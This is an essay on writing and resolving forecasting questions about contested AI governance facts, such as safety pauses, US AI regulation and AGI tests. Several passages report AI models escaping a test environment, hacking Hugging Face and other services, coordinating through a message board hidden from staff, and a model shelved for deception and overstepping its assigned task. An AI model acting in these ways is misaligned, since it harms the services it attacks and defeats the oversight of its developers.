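# Designing forecasting questions about contested social facts in AI governance

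## Forecasting questions and contested social facts

A forecasting question is a written question about the future. People assign probabilities to its possible answers, and someone later declares the answer so that each forecast can be scored. Researchers and funders who work on AI use these questions to estimate how likely it is that, for example, Congress will regulate the technology or a company will stop training a model it considers dangerous. The *resolution criteria* are the written conditions that determine a question's answer, and the *resolver* is the person, panel, vote or program that declares it. Sometimes the resolver closes a question without an answer and no forecasts are scored, which is called *annulment*.

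A forecasting question about next month's oil price is easy to resolve. Questions about AI governance are often harder because they concern *contested social facts*. A contested social fact is a state of affairs that depends on human institutions or classifications, and informed people disagree about whether it exists even when they know about the same events.

### The parts of a question

In December 2024 Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, opened a market on whether any major AI company would pause research for safety reasons before 2027. Under the full terms in Kalshi's contract file, *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays one dollar if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons.

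Under the contract file, evidence may come from the four companies' own releases or from reporting in The New York Times. The one-line rule shown to traders, as copied in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, names only the newspaper. A company's blog post would therefore be enough under the contract file but perhaps not under the one-line rule. A named source may also be unavailable. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi hits pause on flight cancellation contracts*, reported that Kalshi called off the contracts after the tracking service FlightAware refused to let Kalshi use its data. Critics of the traders had also worried about sabotage at airports.

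The deadline is January 1, 2027, and the market closes early if a pause happens first. Kalshi's staff resolve the market, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). The file has no explicit annulment clause, but Kalshi has the right to determine the payouts if nobody can determine an outcome on the expiry date. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has explicit rules for this situation. It closes a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the events are clear but the text does not cover them or one of its assumptions has failed. Both are annulments in the sense above, since neither produces a score.

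Traders on Kalshi gave an AI research pause a 10% chance on June 3, 2026. One of them had already objected, in a comment preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, that companies routinely pause development and delay releases over safety concerns. A real case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued.

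ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describe the same announcement, one as a pause and the other as a slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. Kalshi's wording is very loose, and two weeks without training on "any model" appears to satisfy it, provided that hardening a test environment counts as a safety reason.

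An older question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), had a higher bar. It required a company to announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size, and its 85 forecasters gave that a 2.5% chance. Its deadline passed at the end of 2025, so the August events could not count. If they had fallen inside the window, the question would have been hard to resolve. OpenAI named no size limit, but a literal reader could argue that holding back the largest run amounts to pausing everything above the second largest.

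### Where people forecast

Platforms differ in who may write a question, what forecasters can gain and who resolves the question. Metaculus collects probabilities, not bets. Volunteer moderators review each proposed question, and the site publishes a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Its administrators resolve all but a few important questions, which go to a named "resolution council". Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's winning team in a US intelligence tournament, also collects probabilities, from the public on an open site and from selected "superforecasters" for paying clients. Its staff write and resolve the questions. On Manifold, anyone can open a market in play money and then resolve it. A creator who thinks the event only partly happened may resolve the market at, say, 75% Yes, which *How bad is it to resolve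 a market as N/A?* recommends over endless argument. Polymarket and Kalshi take bets in real money. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency and sends disputed outcomes to a vote of token holders, while Kalshi is a federally regulated exchange that resolves its own markets. For expert panels, researchers recruit specialists and ask them directly, often about dates so distant that nobody will score the answers for decades.

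### The Brier score

The best-known way to score a probability comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. In its common form for a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the pause a 13% chance would score (0.13 − 1)², or about 0.757, if the question resolved Yes, and about 0.017 if it resolved No. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for its community's combined forecast on questions that resolved in 2021.

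The *o* in the formula is whatever the resolver declares. Suppose a forecaster believes that the resolver will declare Yes with probability *q*. Her expected score for reporting *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second falls to its minimum of zero when she reports exactly *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this "proper", and this is why people trust the Brier score to draw out honest forecasts. But she does best by forecasting the resolver's verdict honestly, even if she would judge the event differently. Say she is 80% sure that a company will do something she would call a safety pause, and only 30% sure that the resolver will agree. Reporting 30% gives her an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 80% gives her a worse score of 0.46.

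Because an annulled question doesn't affect a forecaster's score, her best report is the probability of Yes among scored cases. If she expects the resolver to annul every borderline pause, she should forecast as though borderline pauses did not exist. Traders have a similar incentive, since a contract pays on the declared outcome. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at 13 cents, the price is roughly a 13% forecast that Kalshi will declare Yes.

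None of this matters much when the verdict and the event are sure to coincide. Forecasters have a test for that.

### The clairvoyance test

One test of a forecasting question is whether someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant. Decision analysts, including Ronald Howard of Stanford, used this test well before forecasting websites existed. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit the version for forecasters to Tetlock and give examples of questions that fail. One is whether two countries will be "at war", which is unclear because governments now seldom declare war and prefer to speak of special military operations. Another is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. A clairvoyant could watch everything the AI did and still not know which actions revealed a goal, or whose goal it was.

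Writers usually repair such a question by tying it to something a named party will publish. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, started with "Will Congress do a good job?" and changed it to whether Congress's approval rating would exceed 40% on December 1, 2026. It then specified the New York Times tracker and the first update after that date. The last version passes the test, but it is no longer about whether Congress does a good job, because an unpopular Congress can legislate well.

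The pause question cannot be resolved from its headline alone. A clairvoyant watching OpenAI's data centres in August 2026 would see some jobs stop and others continue, but would still need to know how much has to stop for it to count as a pause.

### Why some facts fail the test

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle distinguished *brute facts* from *institutional facts*. A brute fact, such as the presence of snow near the summit of Everest, would hold even if there were no human institutions. An institutional fact exists only because people accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain printed piece of paper (X) counts as a five-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). If a cluster of chips drew no power for two weeks, that is a brute fact, but the company "paused" only if people count facts of that kind as a pause.

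Institutional facts can make good forecasting questions. Whether the President has signed a bill is an institutional fact, and a clairvoyant could answer at once because the Constitution and the official record leave almost no doubt about what counts as signing. The same is true of election results and central bank rates. Problems arise when a question depends on a status that no accepted procedure confers. For example, no office certifies that a country has "regulated AI" or that a firm has "paused for safety". The question writer then has to supply the missing rule and appoint a resolver to apply it. In Searle's terms, the resolver makes a new institutional fact, which is that this event counts as Yes on this website.

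Even a carefully written rule does not settle disputes over some words. W. B. Gallie gave the classic account in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), with examples including art, democracy and social justice. He illustrated the idea with an imaginary sport in which each team has its own style, the title of "champions" belongs to whichever team plays best, and no official judge awards it. Each team's supporters can give real reasons for their choice, and counting points would not settle the matter.

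Gallie set out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must be *appraisive*, meaning that applying it credits its object with some achievement. The achievement must be internally complex, and people must be able to describe it differently by ranking its parts differently. The concept must be open to revision as circumstances change. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept. All parties must trace the concept to a shared exemplar, as democrats of many kinds look back to the same revolutions, and their competition must plausibly sustain or improve the exemplar's achievement.

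The requirement of an exemplar answers the objection that people who rank the parts differently simply have two concepts and one word. If they do, a question writer can end the dispute by writing two questions and giving each its own name. But if Gallie is right, people will still disagree about which question is about democracy, even if both produce good numbers. David Collier, Fernando Daniel Hidalgo and Andra Olivia Maciuceanu reviewed fifty years of this debate in *Essentially Contested Concepts: Debates and Applications* (2006), applying Gallie's conditions to democracy and the rule of law. They treat the conditions as a flexible framework more than a checklist. They also discuss "decontestation", the political theorist Michael Freeden's term for fixing one meaning within a particular setting, which is what resolution criteria do for a single question.

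### Three sources of dispute

People can disagree about an outcome because evidence is missing, boundaries are vague, or their values conflict. Better drafting helps much more with some of these causes than with others.

Missing evidence is the simplest problem. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. Many people had believed that GPT-5 had been in training since 2023, so a user opened a market, *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*, on whether an earlier run had failed in secret. Whether OpenAI had started and dropped such a run was a matter of fact that a clairvoyant would have had little trouble with, but the resolver had no access to the company's servers. The writer therefore made Yes depend on a report in a reputable outlet such as The Information. That makes the question answerable, but a No could mean either that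 no run was abandoned or that one was and nobody talked.

Vague boundaries remain even when all the evidence is public. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* AI was a careful attempt to define what would count as binding regulation enacted before 2026. A qualifying law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and go beyond general technology rules. Executive orders, research funding and mere definitions did not count. RAND's team would decide any remaining cases by the "spirit" of the phrase "substantive regulation".

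The TAKE IT DOWN Act was a difficult case for the question from the start. Congress had just passed the Act, which bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and the President signed it in May 2025. The law is binding and mentions artificial intelligence, and RAND's own list of binding requirements included "prohibited uses or applications of technologies", so there was a respectable case for Yes. The main evidence against it was the background note, where RAND had written that the Act addressed the publication of content and did not directly regulate AI systems. The crowd finished at 99% No, and RAND resolved the question No. This gave the crowd a good Brier score, which partly rewards forecasters for reading the note.

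Other writers drew the line elsewhere for 2026:

| Question | Does an executive order count? | What the measure must do |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* | Yes | Put a new safety requirement on private AI developers or deployers, based on a model's general capability |
| Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* | No | Contain at least one listed provision, such as a ban on releasing specific AI systems or a limit on training |

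The wording in the first row comes from Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a market that resolves the same way as Metaculus's question. An order requiring companies to test their most capable general models before release would resolve Yes on Metaculus and No on Polymarket. A statute banning one narrow kind of AI product could well resolve No on Metaculus and Yes on Polymarket. Copies of the two pages showed 21% and 28%, but that gap is not evidence that forecasters disagree about Congress, because the questions have different criteria.

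This kind of vagueness doesn't have to involve politics. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. The two bettors needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant. Presumably neither man had strong feelings about what counts as a restaurant, and the arbiter's definitions settled the dispute.

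Disputes over values are different, as the July 2026 break-in shows. People who worry about AI risk use "warning shot" for an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but limited enough to leave time to act. OpenAI used the phrase to describe the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026). The main events are not in dispute. Forlini reported that the agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. After the hack, safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development.

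Someone who supports that letter has good reason to call the break-in a warning shot, since the label implies that a response is due. Someone who thinks the real failure was poor isolation of a test environment may accept everything in the logs but reject the label, because it turns a security lapse into an argument for slowing the whole field. A third person may find the phrase too mild, because five services were hacked and a warning shot isn't supposed to hit anything. In August, part of the disagreement was still about evidence, as OpenAI had not yet published its full technical account. More logs can reduce that part, but they can't settle how much harm a "warning" may include or what people owe each other after one. The term is a marginal case by Gallie's standard, since it is appraisive and complex but has no exemplar that all sides revere. It still presents a question writer with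 the same problem as "democracy" does.

Metaculus's two kinds of annulment fit the first two sources fairly well. "Ambiguous" covers missing evidence, and "Annulled" covers question wording that does not address the case. Metaculus has no label for disagreements over values, and mostly tries to keep such questions off the site or convert them into something observable. One obvious way to convert them is to ask whether some official or company will use the disputed words. The site's checklist for approving questions advises against this unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. Metaculus explains that public figures under pressure use vague or softened phrases, and forecasters then argue about whether those count. In this case OpenAI did use the words, so a question on whether it would do so could have resolved Yes without trouble, but that would have given the person who blames the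 test environment no reason to change his mind.

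## From a concept to resolution criteria

Political scientists also have to turn disputed concepts into something observable, as when they score countries on democracy. Robert Adcock and David Collier set out the steps for doing this in *Measurement Validity* (2001). They wrote for researchers who classify past cases, but the writer of a forecasting question takes the same steps before the case exists.

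### Four levels between an idea and an answer

Adcock and Collier distinguish four levels. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings people attach to a term. The *systematized concept* is the one explicit definition a researcher chooses from that range. *Indicators* are the observable things the researcher uses to judge whether, or how far, a case fits the definition. *Scores* are the results of applying the indicators to each case.

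| Level | In a study of democracy | In a question about an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "democracy" | Everything people mean by "a leading AI company paused for safety reasons" |
| Systematized concept | Voters choose the government in free elections, and it has real power to rule | A company near the front of the field stops work on a more capable model because it considers the work dangerous |
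| Indicator | Rules for rating elections and civilian control of the army | The resolution criteria |
| Score | 5 out of 10 for one country in one year | Yes, No or annulment |

Question writers often skip defining the concept. Kalshi's pause contract lists activities that a company might stop, but it doesn't define what makes stopping them a pause. When OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, traders could compare the event with the contract's wording, but they had no definition of a pause to check that wording against.

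Researchers also move back up the levels. In parts of Latin America, elected governments qualified as democratic even though the army still controlled whole areas of policy, so some scholars added the requirement that an elected government must have real power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this kind of change a "friendly amendment" because it brings the definition closer to what its users already had in mind. A question writer can amend a draft in the same way, but an amendment made after people have submitted forecasts changes what they were forecasting.

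### Arguing about the definition or about the measurement

Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep disputes about concepts separate from disputes about measurement. Suppose a researcher gives Mexico a democracy score of 5 out of 10 for the years before 2000, when the long-ruling party lost the presidency. One critic might accept the researcher's definition of democracy but object that the scoring rules apply it badly. This critic is questioning *measurement validity*, or how well the scores capture the definition. Another critic might think the definition omits something essential to democracy, and better scoring would not resolve that objection.

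Both complaints come up with AI pauses. Suppose a company cancels the release of a finished model because it behaved badly in tests, and the question resolves Yes. Someone who thinks a pause means stopping development will object to the definition, and the writer can answer her by changing the headline or writing another question. Someone else may agree that cancelled releases count but suspect that the model was merely disappointing and that the company used safety as an excuse. Evidence about the model could settle that dispute.

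This separation works less well for forecasts than for journal articles. An article includes its definition, but readers usually see only a forecast's headline and percentage. Even criteria that match their definition perfectly can mislead a reader who sees "AI pause: 10%" and assumes a different definition. Adcock and Collier warn that a term's usual meanings limit how researchers can define it, and that researchers who go outside those meanings risk being misunderstood. A question's headline should therefore include as much of the definition as will fit, because disclaimers in the fine print are not enough.

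### Four versions of the pause question

The table below gives four sets of criteria for the phrase "a leading AI company paused for safety reasons", all covering 2026. The test case is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall on November 17 ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026).

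| Version | Resolves Yes if a leading AI company... | Verdict after the September shelving | Verdict after the November release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | announces that it has stopped training a model and cites safety | No | No |
| Withheld release | announces that it will not release a model as planned and cites safety | Yes | Yes |
| Delay | releases a model more than 30 days after the planned date and cites safety for the delay | Too early to tell | Yes or No, depending on how the resolver counts |
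| Panel | paused for safety reasons, according to at least two of three named experts | Depends on the panel | Probably No under the definition above |

These verdicts are based only on the Astra events. OpenAI's August announcement would already have resolved the halt version as Yes. The September announcement concerned a release, and a company can shelve one model while it trains the next.

The delay version gives the least certain answer, although its number makes it look the most exact. OpenAI had planned the launch for "October" without naming a day. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived at most 47 days late counting from October 1, which is enough for a Yes, but at most 17 days late counting from October 31, which is not. Both counts also depend on treating GPT-6.2 Astra as the delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. If it was a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, and a literal resolver could decide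 that a cancelled model was never delayed.

A panel that applied the definition would have good reason to vote No. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The successor followed about seven weeks later. These releases suggest that OpenAI had not stopped developing more capable models. But a panel that saw only the headline could reasonably vote Yes, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over dangerous behaviour.

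The word "leading" needs an indicator too. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* counts delayed product releases, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra appears to qualify, but the company must also have a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. In early September OpenAI was still reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors put a value on private companies, but people could dispute whether that value is a "market capitalization", and the answer could decide how a question about AI safety resolves. *Long list of AI questions* instead defines a leading lab as one that, in the previous two years, carried out a training run whose compute was within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This is closer to what people mean by "leading" in AI, although companies don't always publish the size of their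 runs.

### Checking the criteria before a question opens

Adcock and Collier group the ways of checking a measure into three kinds of validation, none of which is sufficient alone. A question writer can try each kind on a draft question by applying the draft to past events.

In *content validation*, the writer checks whether the criteria leave out parts of the definition or include things that don't belong. The halt version omits pauses that a company keeps secret and includes a halt to a minor model, which the definition excludes. The withheld-release version has a more serious fault because it concerns release, while the definition concerns development. A writer who cares mainly about what reaches the public could choose a different definition, which the withheld-release version would easily match.

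*Convergent/discriminant validation* compares indicators' scores. Two indicators of the same concept should mostly agree, and should agree less with indicators of a different concept. Three events from 2026 allow a small trial: OpenAI's August pause, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's training pause. Around September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models misbehaved in security tests, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

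The halt version resolves Yes for both training pauses and No for the shelving. The withheld-release version resolves the opposite way in all three cases, provided that neither pause involved cancelling a planned release. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit the suspicion that the halt version measures decisions about development and the withheld-release version measures decisions about products.

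The discriminant half of the check would test whether "cites safety" separates delays made for safety from ordinary ones. Companies have reasons to cite safety even when it isn't the main cause. Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to appear more attuned to safety while both were reportedly preparing to go public. A question writer could collect past delays and see whether those that companies blamed on safety came with a disclosed incident, an outside review or specific test results more often than other delays did. If they didn't, the phrase does little to identify safety decisions.

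*Nomological/construct validation* starts from a causal claim that researchers already accept and checks whether the new scores fit it. Adcock and Collier summarise this as "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure". One candidate claim is that companies pause more often after serious incidents. Scores from the halt version fit this claim, since both training pauses followed incidents that came to light in July. They fit poorly with another candidate claim, that a real pause slows a company down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI on August 10 as pausing portions of its work on Astra, but GPT-6 Astra was on sale the next month. Two weeks may be too short to visibly delay a release, or the halt version may count stops that are too small to matter.

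I would not put much weight on either claim. This kind of validation is the hardest to use for AI governance because researchers have few well-established causal claims to assume. It can also be circular. If researchers choose criteria because pauses follow incidents under those criteria, they can't later cite the resolved questions as evidence that incidents cause pauses.

### A real question: US law on AI safety

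The 2026 contest question on a US "AI safety" statute or executive order has a fuller definition than most. The criteria, as copied by Manifold, define an AI safety requirement as one intended to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or potential for misuse. Examples include mandatory risk assessments, red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system and find its weaknesses), incident reports and limits on deployment. Rules for a specific application, audience or type of content don't count, because the requirement must be based on general capability. Rules on privacy, copyright and federal procurement are also excluded.

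In this question, the background concept is the US government regulating AI for safety, and the systematized concept is a new, capability-based requirement on private companies. The indicator is a statute or executive order containing at least one such requirement, and the score will be how Metaculus resolves the question after the window closes on December 31, 2026.

The White House's June 2 order on frontier models, the most capable general models, is a difficult case. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). It is an executive order, concerns private developers, and provides for safety evaluations of highly capable models. But it does not qualify as a "requirement", because participation is voluntary and the government gains no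 power to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

Forecasters seem to have read it that way. The 21% forecast on Metaculus, from 820 forecasters, dates from after the order, and the page listed "Watered down EO" among the factors that lowered the probability. In May, before the order, an automated trader on Manifold had raised its estimate from 12% to 45% on news that the White House was considering requiring models to be vetted for safety before release. An order did follow, but the trader's estimate had assumed a mandatory version.

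The same trader mentioned the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on age checks and safety disclosures for chatbots. That bill would probably not count even if it became law, because it regulates a particular application and audience. A law requiring incident reports for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing would be harder to classify. Computing is a common stand-in for capability, so the question would more naturally resolve Yes, but a strict resolver could object that capability appears nowhere in the law.

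Content validation reveals a larger gap in the contest question. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive about two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive can't resolve the question Yes because it was issued to one company under existing powers and is neither a statute nor an executive order. Another Manifold market, on US regulation of high-capability models, excludes the directive by name, along with voluntary frameworks. Polymarket's question on an AI safety bill requires a signed bill, so it excludes both the directive and the June order.

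All three questions give No for both of the government's June actions. Adcock and Collier warn that indicators can agree for reasons other than validity, which a naive convergent check would miss. Here, all three questions are weighted toward formal, general law. Someone who wants to know whether Washington has begun to control frontier AI could read three No answers and miss most of what happened in June.

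### Common drafting failures

The AI Forecasting Dictionary, an online guide for people who write questions about AI, lists faults in resolution criteria under the title *Best practices for question writing*. Most are failures of content validity in the sense above, and the pause question is vulnerable to all of them.

*Ambiguity* is the use of a term with many meanings. The guide's example is "AGI", and "paused" is another such term. *Underspecification* means that the criteria don't cover a plausible situation. One example in the guide is a question that resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition beats humans. If an article found that it beats humans in some domains but loses in most others, the criteria wouldn't determine how the question resolves. The delay version of the pause question is also underspecified, because its wording doesn't cover a company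 that cancels one model and releases a similar one under a new number.

A *spurious resolution* satisfies a question's wording but not its intention. One question, adapted from the Good Judgment Project's tournament, asked about an incident causing loss of life in the South China Sea, where several countries have rival claims. A fatal accident in which a warship ran over a fishing boat would have resolved it Yes. Kalshi's pause contract could also resolve spuriously. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, staff who receive an urgent alert about a model's behaviour are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the activity is a training run, stopping it for an hour would be a pause in training "any model" for safety reasons, though few people who trade on an AI pause have such a short stop in mind.

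*Trivial pathways* are harder to spot, because the verdict may be reasonable even though the probability depends on something the writer didn't care about. The guide's example is a question on when an AI will be superhuman at the game Angry Birds. The writer wanted to learn about progress in reasoning about physics, but hardly anyone was working on the game, so the forecast mostly depended on whether a competent team would try. For questions about pauses, one such pathway is publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed pauses that had already begun, so a forecast about announcements is partly a forecast of how open their communications staff will be. Another is the release schedule. A company that launches three models in a month has many more chances to withhold one than a company that launches one a year, even if both are equally cautious.

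Allan Dafoe gave a compact test for these faults in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). If *E* is the important event and *Y* is a Yes under the criteria, a good indicator has

P(*Y* | *E*) ≈ 1 and P(not *Y* | not *E*) ≈ 1.

Spurious resolutions lower the second probability, since they produce a Yes without the event. Secret pauses lower the first.

The last fault is a badly set threshold, which the guide calls "failed parameter tuning". Its advice is to choose numbers that leave the outcome as uncertain as possible. A question on when AI could do 100% of jobs may have a very different answer from one on 99.999%, because a few odd jobs could hold out for uninteresting reasons. Information theory supports the advice up to a point. The expected information from learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is

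*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which comes to 1 bit at 50% and only about 0.19 bits at 3%. But the most uncertain threshold isn't always the most useful one. A government that would act only if a company stopped for six months needs the probability of a six-month stop, even if that is 3%, and a coin-flip question about a ten-day stop is a poor substitute.

Thresholds can also become outdated. Adcock and Collier point out that one indicator may mean different things in different settings, and suggest adjusting it to make cases comparable. A thirty-day delay was short when companies released a major model once a year, but is long when OpenAI launches several in a month. To compare years, a writer could measure a delay as a share of the company's usual interval between releases.

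### Rigor and relevance

Every repair so far makes a question easier to resolve but may also move it away from what people wanted to know. Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock discuss this trade-off between rigor and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Forecasting tournaments work best with questions that resolve soon and without argument, because organisers need those resolutions to score people and learn who forecasts well. But decisions about extreme risks depend on events that are distant or hard to define, and short-term stand-ins for them are difficult to find.

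Resolution criteria can be unambiguous and still produce the wrong answer. Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes an old Tradesports contract on whether a North Korean missile would leave the country's airspace. Tradesports had named the US Department of Defense as the only source that could confirm this. North Korea launched a missile that did leave its airspace, but the Department declined to confirm the details, so the contract resolved No.

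Gil observes that such a mismatch harms different people depending on whether forecasters see it coming. The Tradesports traders apparently did not, and they lost money, but their prices were still useful forecasts of a launch. If they had expected the Department's silence, they would have kept their money, but their prices would have misled anyone trying to learn about missiles. Experienced forecasters can therefore make a badly aligned question less informative. The same applies to a pause contract that depends on one newspaper, because skilled traders will price in the chance that the newspaper never uses the word "paused".

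Gil's alternative is to leave some ambiguity and let a trusted arbiter follow the spirit of the question. This keeps the question relevant, but forecasters must then predict how the arbiter will rule. The arbiter may still be unsure of the answer, as the judge of the bet on cultured meat was even after giving a verdict. Gil also suggests asking about several measurable proxies at once, so that less depends on any one of them capturing the intended concept.

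Many drafts can be improved on both counts, and the trade-off only arises once a draft is reasonably good. For example, the halt version of the pause question improves if it requires the company to stop training a model more capable than any it has released, for more than ten consecutive days, because of risks from the model itself. That excludes the one-hour stop after an alert and the halt to a minor model. Anthropic's pause of several weeks and OpenAI's two-week pause in August would probably still count, but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would not. With a threshold of "more than 14 days", the resolver would need the exact hours to decide whether OpenAI's "two-week pause" counted.

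## Questions about AGI whose criteria miss the concept

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define than an AI pause, and more depends on how it is defined. Companies have written the term into charters and contracts, and people cite forecasts of AGI's arrival when they plan research or policy. The term roughly means an AI that can do whatever a capable person can do, but people disagree about whether that includes physical work, whether the system must learn a new job on its own, and how many people it has to outperform.

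In 2026, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as expecting people to later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. Independent researchers objected that the model's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization. In the second half of that year, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one. These dates don't contradict Brockman, because the forecasters were predicting when a system would pass certain tests.

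### The tests

The weaker question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It resolves when someone publicly announces a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big"
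- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This clause stops a developer from bundling four specialist programs and calling the bundle general.

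The stronger question has the same structure but harder tests. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it. It must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. It must also average at least 90% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many fields, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, on the first attempt.

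The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined criteria from the two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, lists the tournament's criteria for "Advanced AI". They include the stronger question's conversation, knowledge and programming tests, but replace the model car test with the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

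| Test | Question | Part of AGI it stands for | Does it still measure that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner-type Turing test | Weak | Ordinary conversation | Hardly, since chatbots now converse fluently |
| Winograd schemas | Weak | Common sense | Hardly, since models may have seen the published answers |
| SAT mathematics | Weak | Reasoning about problems on a page | Hardly, since the exam is too easy for current models |
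| Montezuma's Revenge | Weak, tournament | Learning an unfamiliar task with little feedback | Partly, since the game is no longer unfamiliar |
| Two-hour Turing test | Strong, tournament | Understanding under hostile questioning | Partly, since it also rewards hiding superhuman skill |
| Model car | Strong | Physical skill | Yes, if AGI includes physical work |
| Multiple-choice exam | Strong, tournament | Breadth of knowledge | Hardly, since the best models are near the ceiling |
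| Programming problems | Strong, tournament | Writing software | Only for short, self-contained programs |

### What the tests leave out or add

Montezuma's Revenge was a sensible choice in 2020 because points in the game are so rare that a program learning by trial and reward gets almost no feedback. The player collects keys and avoids traps in an underground temple. Epoch AI, a research group that builds its own game-based benchmark, regards learning a game as a reasonable proxy for learning a new job or piece of science, but it prefers obscure games that models don't already know from training. Montezuma's Revenge dates from 1984, and maps and walkthroughs are widely available online, so a language model that had memorised the 24 rooms could pass without showing much ability to explore.

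Newer benchmarks test the same skill more directly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore, model its surroundings, choose goals when rewards are sparse, and plan, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A question written today would probably use a benchmark like this, though it too could become outdated.

The two-hour Turing test is flawed in a different way because it requires a system to imitate human limits as well as human abilities. Judges can identify a machine that answers too quickly or knows too much law and chemistry. Companies also have little commercial reason to train an assistant to convincingly deny being an AI, so a highly capable system could fail the test because it lacks that training.

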